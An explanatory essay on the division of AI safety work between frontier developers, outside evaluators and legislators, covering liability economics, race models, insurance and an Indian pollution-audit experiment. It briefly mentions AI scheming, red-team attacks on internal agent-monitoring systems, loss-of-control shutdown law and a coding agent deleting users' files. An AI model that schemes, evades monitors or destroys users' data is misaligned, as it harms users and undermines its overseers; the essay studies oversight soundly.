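# Who should make AI safe: developers, outside evaluators or legislators

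## The three parties and what each can do

Three groups affect the safety of the most capable AI systems: the companies that build them, the outside bodies that examine them, and the legislators who write the rules. In September 2026 the division of work between these groups became a public dispute. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who regards safety as an engineering problem, told a conference in San Francisco that "We don't need any new laws" (Stanciuc, *"We don't need any new laws," Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*, 2026). A few days earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei had asked every leading AI company to take in outside evaluators to work among its staff, as his own company, Anthropic, would. He had also called on governments to require this.

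The two men agree on more than this suggests. Huang also said that companies should not release AI products unless they are confident of their safety, according to dpa-AFX's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Safety Is An Engineering Challenge* (2026). They disagree about who else should have a say. The companies at issue are frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose models. How much an outsider or a government can do about one of these models depends a good deal on the stage of its life cycle.

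### The life of a model

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, computers adjust the weights, first so that the model predicts large amounts of text well, and then so that it produces the answers and actions its trainers reward. The developer's staff choose the data and the rewards. They can inspect the weights, record the model's internal activity, compare partly trained versions and halt the run. Nobody outside can do any of this by default, and a government may not even know that a run has begun. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic gave compute and training information as examples of what it considers too commercially sensitive to publish. Specialists call access to weights, internal activity or training data "white-box" access, and access to only the model's answers "black-box"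 access.

The second stage is internal deployment, when a developer uses a model inside the company, often well before the public can. Staff may have the model write code, run experiments or help to build its successor. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) expects the world's most advanced systems to be used internally first, and concludes that governance of this stage "appears absent". Internal use differs from public use partly because employees may have broader permissions. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that customers reach a model through an interface that limits what they can do, meters their use and logs it. Employees may be able to rewrite the model's standing instructions, adjust the guidelines for its behaviour, connect it to new tools, and have AI systems call on other AI systems with very little human oversight. A model may therefore be able to do the most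 when hardly anyone outside the company can observe it.

Managers can stop internal use of a model whenever they choose. Whether the law can is less clear, partly because it depends on what "deploy" means. *AI Behind Closed Doors* found that in most of the cases it examined, "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release, and that some definitions explicitly included internal use. A rule about "deployed" models might therefore already apply inside the company, though a regulator or a court would have to decide. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, argued in January 2025 that testing before public release is an inadequate framework for managing risk, because models can be dangerous before then. A test in the last weeks before launch is too late to prevent harm that occurred while employees were already using the model.

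Outsiders have traditionally examined models at the third stage, release. A developer may give an evaluator access to an unreleased model, then publish the results or let the evaluator publish them. The evaluator can recommend a delay but cannot impose one.

At this point the developer also decides whether to keep the weights on its own servers or let others download them, which strongly affects who can change or stop the system later. ETV Bharat's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Safety Is "An Engineering Problem"* (2026) reports that Salesforce, a business software company, took Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3 Super, trained it further for customer-management work and runs the result, called Koa, entirely inside its own systems. Salesforce fully controls its copy, so Nvidia has no ready way to alter or withdraw it. Huang's advice to release only what one is confident about matters most for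 open models like this, since the developer can't count on being able to fix them after release.

When customers use a model that the developer hosts, they can see their own requests and the answers, add instructions, connect tools, and stop using it. The developer has much larger powers. It can study the logs (within whatever privacy terms it has agreed to), tighten the safeguards, close accounts, or withdraw the model from everyone at once. Some legislators doubt that the power to withdraw a model will last. After Amodei's essay appeared, US Representative Ted Lieu asked him to certify that Anthropic could turn off its models and agents "now and in the future", as ANI reported in *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). In a post on X, Senator Chris Van Hollen demanded that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra be removed from public use if the company could not guarantee its safety.

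In mid-September 2026, the United States had no single federal AI law comparable to the European Union's AI Act, according to 鲍 (2026) in *黄仁勋：AI安全无需新立法，市场力量已足够*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Democrats and Republicans had proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the means to restrict, suspend or shut them down. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown if a system showed signs of a catastrophic loss of control. Without such a law, an American official who wants a model stopped has to rely on general legal powers, the courts or persuasion.

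### Making, checking and compelling

Arguments about who is "responsible" for AI safety often run together three separate jobs.

Making a system safe means changing the system or the conditions in which it runs. Engineers can retrain it, filter dangerous requests, remove tools it doesn't need, monitor what it does, or decide not to run it at all. For a model on the developer's own servers, only the developer can do these things. If a company such as Salesforce modifies an open model, it becomes responsible for its changes. Outside evaluators help by finding faults, such as a gap in a developer's monitoring system, but the developer's staff still have to fix them.

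Checking means finding out whether the system is safe, or whether the company is doing what it claims. It takes access, technical skill and a willingness to report bad news. Developers do a lot of checking themselves and have far better access than anyone else. The argument for outside evaluators is that the public can't see the evidence behind the company's conclusions and has to take them on trust. Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between what a company understands about its systems and what evaluators understand about them.

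The third job, compelling, means making a developer act whether or not it wants to. Legislators are the obvious people to do this, through the agencies and courts that enforce their laws. According to 鲍, however, Huang thinks market forces already constrain unsafe products sufficiently, which would make customers the enforcers. Amodei indicates his position in a parenthesis in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), where he writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". The two camps disagree mostly about whether developers' willingness is enough or whether a requirement is also needed.

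Safety is an engineering problem, and few people dispute that the engineering is the developer's job, but that leaves open who should check the work and what should happen when it falls short. Amodei supports outside checks, but his support doesn't settle who should design them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), political commentator Dave Karpf agreed with him that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. Karpf then asked whether the industry should be allowed to police and regulate itself at all, given that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

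None of the three jobs can replace the others. Lieu complained that access for evaluators "will have limited effect" if a company can't control its models, and he is right that even an excellent inspection doesn't make a system controllable. Legislators can forbid a company to run a system that nobody knows how to make reliable, but they can't supply the missing engineering by law. And if no one can check whether a developer is meeting a legal duty, the duty still depends, in practice, on trusting the developer.

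### How far outsiders can look

An outside, or third-party, evaluator is an organization other than the developer that tests a model or checks the developer's safety claims. This work varies widely in depth, and METR has done work across most of that range.

The shallowest kind of outside evaluation is a test of one model. The evaluator sets it tasks, such as a long programming job or an attempt to get round a restriction, and records what it does. METR published summaries of such tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. A test can show what a model did under test conditions, but it reveals little about how the company will use the model or whether the company's safeguards are in place day to day.

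An audit checks a company's claims and practices against a stated standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a system of audits that would cover the whole organisation's safety and security practices, and distinguishes several levels of assurance that an auditor might give. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come close to this, but they test whether an argument is sound rather than measure the company against an agreed external standard. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined the part of Anthropic's February 2026 report about AI systems that carry out AI research. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had drawn on a survey about use of the model, and METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, citing the sample size, the coarseness of the questions and their framing.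 The conclusion might still have been correct. The weakness was in the company's reasoning, so testing the model on more tasks would not have exposed it.

Embedded evaluators go further, working inside the developer over a long period with access close to an employee's. Amodei wants them to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess training processes as well as finished models. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wrote that they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow. His precedent is banking, where regulators sometimes station supervisors among a bank's employees. The comparison is imperfect because bank supervisors work for the state, whereas the first evaluators inside Anthropic are there at the company's invitation.

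Outside evaluators can also make short visits, which fall between a review of documents and a permanent desk at the company. In exercises reported in March and October 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic, and later OpenAI, use to monitor AI agents inside the company. Someone from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, also took part in the OpenAI exercise. Both exercises found previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also relied on access that a finished product would not have given. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and METR said it had more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than in earlier outside evaluations.

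Even employee-level access has limits. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff now have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as the company's own risk assessors, but they cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture.

Four bodies come up again and again in this field, two private and two governmental:

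- METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, became independent of the Alignment Research Center in 2023 and concentrates on what AI agents can do on their own. It accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees, as IT之家 reported in *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), and lives on money from individuals, charities and public bodies.
- Apollo Research, which began in London in 2023, looks above all for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers did not intend. It published *AI Behind Closed Doors*.
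- The UK AI Security Institute is a research body within the British government, which founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It tests frontier models and is one of METR's funders.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency. It succeeded the US AI Safety Institute in 2025 and has tested models under voluntary agreements with developers.

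More specialised firms work alongside them. SecureBio, for instance, reviews Anthropic's claims about chemical and biological weapons. California has begun to pass laws on evaluators. Governor Gavin Newsom signed one in 2026 that sets standards for "independent verification organizations", private bodies that would employ evaluators, and another that creates a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

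### What legislators can use

Legislators have three main instruments, and the practical difference between them is largely one of timing.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate people one has harmed. It applies after the harm, and can influence a company beforehand only if the company expects to have to pay. Courts in most countries can already award damages for negligence or defective products, so someone who opposes new AI laws isn't necessarily saying that developers should answer to nobody. Representative Ro Khanna wants to go beyond existing law, and in reply to Amodei he called for mandatory liability and for criminal penalties where an AI system does illegal things. Criminal penalties differ from liability because they punish the offender and need not compensate the victim.

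A standard is a requirement for how a company must behave or what its product must achieve. It might require a developer to test for certain dangers, secure its model weights, or keep a working shutdown mechanism. Companies can adopt standards voluntarily, and a legislature can make them law by requiring compliance and setting a penalty. Standards apply while the work is going on, rather than only after someone is hurt, but someone must first work out what good practice is and write it down, which is difficult when practice changes every few months.

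With a licence, the company needs permission before it acts. Amodei proposed something close to this in June 2026, as The Decoder reported in *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Qualified third parties would test models for four kinds of risk, and a government agency could block or withdraw any model whose risks it found unacceptable. He based the proposal on the US Federal Aviation Administration, since an aircraft has to pass technical inspection before it may carry passengers. Licensing relies more on the state's judgment than the other two instruments do. Officials have to decide before anyone has seen the model in wide use, and a wrong decision either lets a dangerous model through or holds back a useful one.

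Real proposals mix these. The Kill Switch Act would set a standard (keep the ability to shut the system down) and add an emergency power to use it. A law that requires audits makes a company submit to checks that others carry out. People who work on audits disagree about how legal requirements affect the quality of the audits. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind both of the state's new evaluator laws, fears that companies will test their models for show, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent it. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they carry out an assessment only to satisfy the law, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Both could be right, because a legal minimum raises the effort of companies that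 would have done less but may give others a reason to do no more than it requires.

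## Why a firm may spend too little on safety: the economic arguments, 1984 to 2023

A company bears the whole cost of a safety precaution but gets only a small part of the benefit if an accident would mostly hurt other people. Economists call harm to people other than the company and its customers an external cost, and they expect companies to spend too little on preventing it unless something makes them pay for it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a possible brake fault that led to the recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens in 2018. A brake failure could have hurt the cars' occupants, but also pedestrians and other drivers, who had no part in the purchase.

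A firm spends too little on safety when it spends less than x*, the amount that minimizes the total expected cost to society. Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, an entry in a dictionary of economics, writes this total as x + p(x)h, where x is spending on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, and h is the harm an accident does. Beyond x*, another dollar of care prevents less than a dollar of expected harm, so by this standard a firm can also spend too much on safety.

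### When customers pay for safety

Market pressure sometimes leads a company to x* without courts or regulators. Customers who know exactly how risky a product is will pay less for a riskier one, so the company loses money if it neglects safety. Shavell accepts that liability is unnecessary in that case. This is the best economic support for Huang's view that market forces already restrain unsafe products.

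Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, set out what must be true for customers to give a company reason to make its product safe. The company must know how safe the product is. Customers must be able to find out too, either before they buy or from the harm that others suffer, and they must prefer safer products enough to act on it. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years also has a reputation to protect. Askell and colleagues add that the people who run, fund and work for AI companies care about more than profit. In most of their analysis they assume that companies seek profit, because this is the worst case for safety, but they warn that treating companies this way can make the assumption come true.

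Several of these conditions are hard to meet with AI. Customers can't judge the safety of a complex model any better than they can judge aviation software, and even specialists find it hard to explain a neural network's decisions. Customers do learn from frequent failures, so a coding assistant that deletes people's files will soon lose business, but they can learn little from experience about a disaster that hasn't happened yet. And a customer who wants to use a model to attack someone else may prefer the less safe product.

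Askell and colleagues use facial recognition to illustrate the problem of misuse. A company might like to build a system that nobody could use to suppress political speech, but the safeguards may cost more than they bring in if the company isn't liable for misuse and no rule forbids it. Microsoft called for regulation of the technology for this reason. A company that wants to behave well can have a commercial reason to ask for a law, because the law would bind its competitors too.

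### Shavell's four tests

Where customers don't supply the incentive, the state can do it through liability after the harm or through regulation beforehand. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, proposed that the choice between them depends on four things:

- whether the company or the public authority knows more about the risk;
- whether the company could pay in full for the harm it might do;
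- whether the company might escape a lawsuit;
- what each system costs to run.

Liability leaves safety to the developer, but the developer makes its decisions knowing that it may have to pay damages. Anyone who says "existing law suffices" is therefore claiming that liability does well enough on these tests.

A developer's knowledge gives it a strong case for choosing its own precautions. It has the weights, the logs and the engineers, and it can usually tell which precautions are cheap and which would ruin the product. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell argues that regulation fails to reduce risk by the right amount because regulators know less, so a uniform standard is too strict for some companies and too lax for others. But this advantage depends on the developer understanding the danger. Askell and colleagues point out that a company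 with inaccurate information about its own product will spend the wrong amount on safety, and METR's criticism of the evidence in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report suggests that this can happen at a frontier developer.

Victims also hold information, and Shavell explains that liability makes use of it because they often know how the harm happened and have a reason to go to court. Regulation has the advantage when the state must investigate to discover what a company did, or even that harm occurred. A user whose files an AI agent has deleted is in a good position to complain, but a hospital whose computers fail after an attack may never learn that the attacker used an AI model, much less which one.

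Liability also tends to cost less to run than regulation. Shavell cites estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. But society pays these costs only after harm has occurred, whereas a regulator has to keep inspecting careful and careless companies alike. This advantage matters less for frontier AI than for restaurants, because only a few companies train the most capable models, and supervising them would cost little compared with the largest harms that people fear.

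The other two tests go against the developer when the possible harm is very large. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) imagines an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is deciding whether to build a nuclear power plant. An accident could cause billions of dollars of damage, but the utility can lose at most its $100 million. It may therefore build a plant it shouldn't, or spend too little on its safety. Lawyers call a company in this position judgment-proof.

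A company may also avoid paying damages because no one can trace the harm to it or prove that it was the cause. If an attacker used three companies' models, some public software and a lot of skill, a court might struggle to determine what any one company contributed.

Shavell concluded in 1984 that the law had divided the work between liability and regulation fairly sensibly. It relied mainly on liability for ordinary accidents and on heavy regulation for activities that posed serious hazards to health or the environment. By the same reasoning, customers and the courts would deal with most everyday AI failures, and regulators would deal with potential catastrophes. In his 1983 model, it is often best to use liability and regulation together, because regulators know too little and liability deters too little.

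### A worked example

Some invented figures show how much a company's ability to pay can matter. They are not estimates of the risk from any real model.

Suppose a developer can buy a precaution for $500 million a year that would cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion harm from 1% to 0.5%. Expected harm would fall from $10 billion a year to $5 billion. Society would save ten times what the precaution costs, so the developer ought to buy it.

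Now suppose that the developer is strictly liable, meaning it must pay for any harm it causes however careful it was, and that courts can reach $50 billion of its assets. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell explains that someone with $30,000 in assets will treat a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one. Likewise, this developer treats a $1 trillion harm as a $50 billion loss. The precaution would lower its expected payment from $500 million (1% of $50 billion) to $250 million. The developer declines the precaution because it costs $500 million and saves the developer only $250 million.

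To find the break-even point, let A be the assets that courts can reach. The precaution saves the developer 0.5% of A each year, which equals $500 million when A is $100 billion. Once the harm exceeds the developer's assets, its size no longer affects the developer's decision, so a $10 trillion harm would give the same answer as a $1 trillion harm.

A developer that may escape a lawsuit has even less reason to take the precaution. If only one harm in five leads to a judgment, the precaution saves the developer 0.1% of A, and the break-even point rises to $500 billion.

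Economists have a standard remedy for escape from liability. If a company pays for only a fraction q of the harms it causes, Shavell notes, courts can multiply the damages by 1/q, so that the company's expected payment equals the expected harm. With one judgment for every five harms, a $10 billion harm would bring damages of $50 billion, which this developer could just pay. The remedy fails for the largest harms, where it would matter most. Raising the damages for a $1 trillion harm to $5 trillion changes nothing, because the developer already couldn't pay $1 trillion.

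#### If the developer must only show that it took care

Courts mostly use the negligence rule, under which a company pays only if it took less care than the court requires, and keep strict liability for especially dangerous activities such as using explosives. If courts treated the $500 million precaution as the required care, a developer that bought it would avoid all liability, saving 1% of A instead of 0.5%. The break-even point would fall by half, to $50 billion, or to $250 billion if one harm in five led to a judgment. In 1986 Shavell proved more generally that companies start to take proper care at a lower level of assets under negligence than under strict liability.

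This favours existing law, but only if a court can say what proper care is. With brakes, a court can look to decades of engineering practice, but frontier AI developers change their methods every few months and disagree about which precautions work. Shavell notes in his survey of the subject that courts can also push companies into taking too much care if they set the standard wrongly or misjudge what a company did.

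A negligence rule can also lead a developer to run a model that does more harm than good. Even with the $500 million precaution, the model in the example causes $5 billion of expected harm a year, so it is worth running only if it brings in more than $5.5 billion a year. A developer that escapes liability by taking the precaution counts only the $500 million, so it will run the model even if the benefits are worth just $600 million. Shavell observes that the same problem arises with any behaviour that is hard to write into a standard of care, including research and development. For an AI company, this could cover how many experiments it conducts and how quickly it moves from one model to the next.

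#### What a trillion-dollar company stands to lose

Investors now value some frontier developers at more than $1 trillion. If a company's owners could lose all of that, the simple judgment-proof argument no longer explains why it would refuse the precaution in the example. Under strict liability, if the company had to pay for one harm in five, spending $500 million on the precaution would save it $1 billion a year. It would still buy the precaution as long as it expected to pay for more than one harm in ten.

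A company's valuation is a limited safeguard. If the precaution cost $2 billion a year, society should still want it, because it would save society $5 billion. A company with $1 trillion in assets would save only $1 billion, so it would decline. More assets wouldn't change its decision, because it would never owe more than $1 trillion for one harm and would escape paying for four harms in five. If courts multiplied the damages by five to make up for the unpaid harms, the precaution would pay for itself only at a company with at least $2 trillion in assets.

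A company's market valuation also largely reflects profits that investors expect in the future, rather than money it already holds. A disaster could destroy those expectations before any victim reached court, leaving the company unable to pay compensation. The prospect of losing the company's value may still deter its owners, because they lose it whether the money goes to victims or disappears. A high valuation therefore suggests that liability may deter a company, but not that the company could compensate its victims.

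The valuations of the largest companies don't show whether smaller developers could pay damages. A start-up may have few assets, and so may someone who downloads an open model and removes its safeguards. Shavell lists several responses to judgment-proof companies: requiring a minimum level of assets, holding a party with some control over the company liable, regulating the company's safety, or using criminal penalties. A minimum asset requirement would give very large developers an advantage over new competitors, so legislators would have to weigh the loss of competition against the gain in safety.

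### How a race can lower safety

In the examples so far, a developer makes its decision alone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams has a random level of capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so every precaution slows it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works as it should with probability s, and otherwise there is a disaster.

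A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0, where e measures the "enmity" between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e to it. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en). If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. These choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own safety.

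The number of rivals, n, is in the denominator of the fraction, so safety falls as the number of teams grows. With more rivals, each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous, but a small cut in safety still raises its chance of winning by the same amount.

What teams know about each other also changes the result. When each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risk to compensate. When everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses s = gap/e, where the gap is its lead over the second team, or complete safety if the gap is large enough. It therefore takes more risk when a rival is close behind. The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster when e is 1 and μ is 2, meaning that skill can add up to twice as much to a team's score as abandoning all precautions would.

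| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Both patterns have exceptions. When teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters enough, adding teams can reduce the danger, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to come first. Public knowledge can also be safer than private knowledge when skill matters little and enmity is low. But Armstrong and colleagues found that complete ignorance was always safer than either kind of knowledge, and that less enmity always reduced the danger. They suggest building trust, sharing technology, or merging teams.

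A disaster harms the teams in this model along with everyone else, but they still cut safety because each fears that a rival will win. A chief executive who sincerely fears a catastrophe could therefore still take part in a race that makes one more likely, which is close to how Amodei describes the industry in his essay.

The model's weakest assumption is probably that the first powerful AI decides everything. Askell and colleagues think AI development may instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead, with no final winner. Companies in such a race would still have a reason to hurry, especially if the gaps between them were small, but losing one round would harm them less. Askell and colleagues also note that companies that enter a market later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that some economists think these advantages often outweigh those of being first. If so,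 the pressure to cut safety would be weaker than in the model.

The score of c − s is also open to question because it counts safety only as a loss of speed, when some safety work makes a product better. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, objected that teams may have to make an AI safe in at least some respects for it to work in the real world. For example, an AI agent that ignores its instructions is both less useful and more dangerous. The objection is weaker for precautions that customers never notice, such as protecting the weights from thieves or delaying a launch for more tests.

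The model also leaves out customers, courts and regulators, and it assumes that every team knows exactly how much risk it is taking. Real companies disagree about the danger, and the company that sees the least danger has the least reason to slow down. The percentages in the table show the direction of each factor's effect, but they are not forecasts.

The model's finding about information concerns capability, and outside evaluators do publish a good deal about what AI systems can do. Evidence that a rival is taking precautions is different, and could make it possible for companies to agree on a higher level of safety. Askell and colleagues describe responsible development as a collective action problem in which companies may all prefer that everyone is careful, but none wants to be the only careful one. They expect cooperation to be easier when developers trust each other, gain a lot from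 cooperating and lose a lot if everyone defects. It is also easier, they argue, when a company that cooperates alone loses little and a company that cheats gains little. They also recommend opening more of AI development to appropriate oversight.

### Stronger liability and compulsory insurance

Some economists and lawyers would rather reform liability than replace it. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, made a detailed proposal in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would make developers strictly liable by treating the training and deployment of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, and he would require them to carry insurance. No court can collect damages for a harm that bankrupts the company or destroys the legal system, so he would have courts award punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss) in smaller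 accidents that came close to being much worse.

The worked example shows why this could be effective. Suppose that the weakness behind the possible $1 trillion harm also causes accidents costing $100 million, that the yearly chance of one is 10%, and that the same precaution cuts this to 5%. The catastrophe has an expected cost of $10 billion a year. To charge the developer for that risk through the small accidents, a court would have to add $100 billion to the damages for each one. A developer with $50 billion can't pay this, but its yearly chance of losing everything is now 10% instead of 1%. The precaution saves it about $2.5 billion a year in expected damages from the small accidents alone, so it spends the $500 million that the precaution costs.

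Under Weil's proposal, a judge would have to estimate the probability and size of a catastrophe that has never occurred, and decide which small accidents are signs of it. The damages in the example would be a thousand times the victim's loss, but in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards much above nine times the ordinary damages would be constitutional.

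Critics of this approach reply that money can't compensate for the largest harms. If a great many people are dead, there may be nobody to pay and no sum that would make up for it. This objection is true but weaker than it looks, because compensation was never the main reason for liability. Shavell argues that ordinary insurance compensates victims much more cheaply than lawsuits do, so the justification for liability has to come largely from the incentive to prevent harm. Punitive damages in small accidents could provide that incentive without anyone ever paying for the catastrophe. The objection is much stronger if the first serious accident is the catastrophe itself, because no earlier judgment will have changed the developer's behaviour, and only a requirement that applies in advance could have done so.

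Compulsory insurance is meant to turn a distant risk into a yearly bill. An insurer that covered the whole $1 trillion at a fair price would charge $10 billion a year without the precaution and $5 billion with it. Taking the precaution would then save the developer $5 billion a year, the same amount it saves society. The developer would still pay $5 billion a year in premiums to run the model, and might decide that the model wasn't worth running.

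Companies that most need such insurance have little reason to buy it. Shavell's person with $30,000 would have to pay for $100,000 of cover, and seven-tenths of the premium would go towards losses he would never have had to bear himself. This is the case for making insurance compulsory. But insurance can make a company less careful if the insurer can't see what it is doing. In the nuclear example, an insurer can easily check whether the utility has installed a safety device. If it can't tell how well the utility trains its operators, insurance reduces the utility's motive to train them. Similarly, an AI insurer could confirm that a developer has a monitoring system much more easily than it could find out whether employees act on the alerts, and it would probably have to hire auditors.

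The size of the possible losses is a further obstacle to insurance. An insurer that promises to pay $1 trillion can pay no more than its own assets cover, so it could be judgment-proof too. Insurers also usually set prices from records of past losses, which don't exist for catastrophes caused by AI.

Regulators have weaknesses too, so these problems don't by themselves show that regulation is better. *Modeling the Choice Between Regulation and Liability in Terms of Social Welfare* compares two ways to protect the environment. One makes financiers liable or requires full insurance, and the other relies on a regulator that companies may have captured, so that it favours the firms it should restrain. Either can be the better choice, depending on factors such as the cost of protection, the probability of an accident, the damage it would do and how biased the regulator is.

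### Licensed private regulators

Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, proposed a different arrangement in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019) and developed it in another paper in 2023. They wanted to keep government's power to compel companies without relying on its technical knowledge. A government would set outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate, license private regulators, and require every developer to hire one. The regulators would compete for developers' business and work out how to reach the outcomes, through rules, tests or monitoring software. The government would supervise the regulators and could withdraw the licence of any that failed.

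Of Shavell's tests, the proposal mainly addresses the one about knowledge. A private regulator can pay more than a government agency, hire specialists and change its methods without waiting for a legislature. Competition gives it a reason to find cheaper ways to achieve the same safety. Because it acts before any harm occurs, it does not depend on the developer's ability to pay damages or on a victim's ability to prove a case. California's 2026 law on independent verification organizations similarly has private bodies do the checking to standards set by the state.

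The arrangement works best when the government can measure the outcome. For self-driving cars, it could count crashes per million miles and would soon learn which private regulators were doing badly. Catastrophes are too rare to compare regulators this way. Suppose one regulator's developers run a 1% yearly risk of disaster and another's run 0.5%, as in the worked example. The chance of ten years without a disaster is about 90% for the first and 95% for the second, so the government would most likely see no disasters under either. It would have to judge the regulators by other evidence, such as near misses or the quality of their tests, which would require much of the technical knowledge that the proposal was meant to let it do without.

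Competition among regulators could reduce safety if developers can choose their regulator and the government can't tell a strict one from a lenient one, because a regulator can then win business by being lenient. Credit rating agencies had much the same incentive, since the issuers of the bonds they rated paid their fees.

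## How auditors paid by the firms they check have performed in other industries

Companies usually choose and pay the outside auditors who check their accounts, their food or their pollution, so these auditors have the same reason to be lenient as credit rating agencies do. The best evidence on how much harm this arrangement does, and whether a government can prevent it, comes from a two-year experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

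### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. An audit firm visits the plant in three seasons, measures the pollution in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state's Pollution Control Board. On paper, the board can close a plant that submits no audit or strike off an auditor who files false reports, and no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

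But the plants hired the auditors, and hardly anyone checked the auditors' work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost around 40,000. For 24,000 rupees, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements.

With the board's cooperation, Duflo and colleagues randomly divided all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities.

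| | Ordinary audits (240 plants) | Reformed audits (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in year one; 35,000 to 52,500 in year two, depending on accuracy |
| Back-checks | None that affected the auditor | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings |

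The colleges sent staff unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit, to measure the same pollutants in the same places. Auditors knew the odds of these back-checks but not where they would happen. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants with ordinary audits, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare how honestly the two groups of auditors reported.

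The ordinary audits were very unreliable. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that only 41% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just under the limit, compared with only 19% of the colleges' readings. Auditors seem to have made up figures that were legal but not suspiciously low.

Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings in ordinary audits falsely showed a plant within the limit, compared with about 5% in the reformed audits. The two groups were audited at the same time, so a general change in Gujarat can't explain the difference. Better auditors can't explain it either, because 15 of the 34 audit firms in the second year worked in both groups, and those firms reported more pollution under the new rules.

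Plants with reformed audits also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how much readings usually vary). Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while air pollution showed no clear change.

Almost all of this reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose only from 57% to 60%, which could be chance. Honest reports probably changed what plants did only where the board was likely to act on them. The board threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit.

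The size of the average fall in pollution is less certain than its direction, because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary group. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They think the extreme readings were real, because those plants had long records of violations.

The experiment can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because it changed who chose the auditor, who paid, how much they paid and whether anyone repeated the readings, all at the same plants. There were too few plants to test each change separately, and the researchers expected some changes not to work on their own. For example, an auditor who was paid more but whose readings nobody repeated could keep the money without auditing any better.

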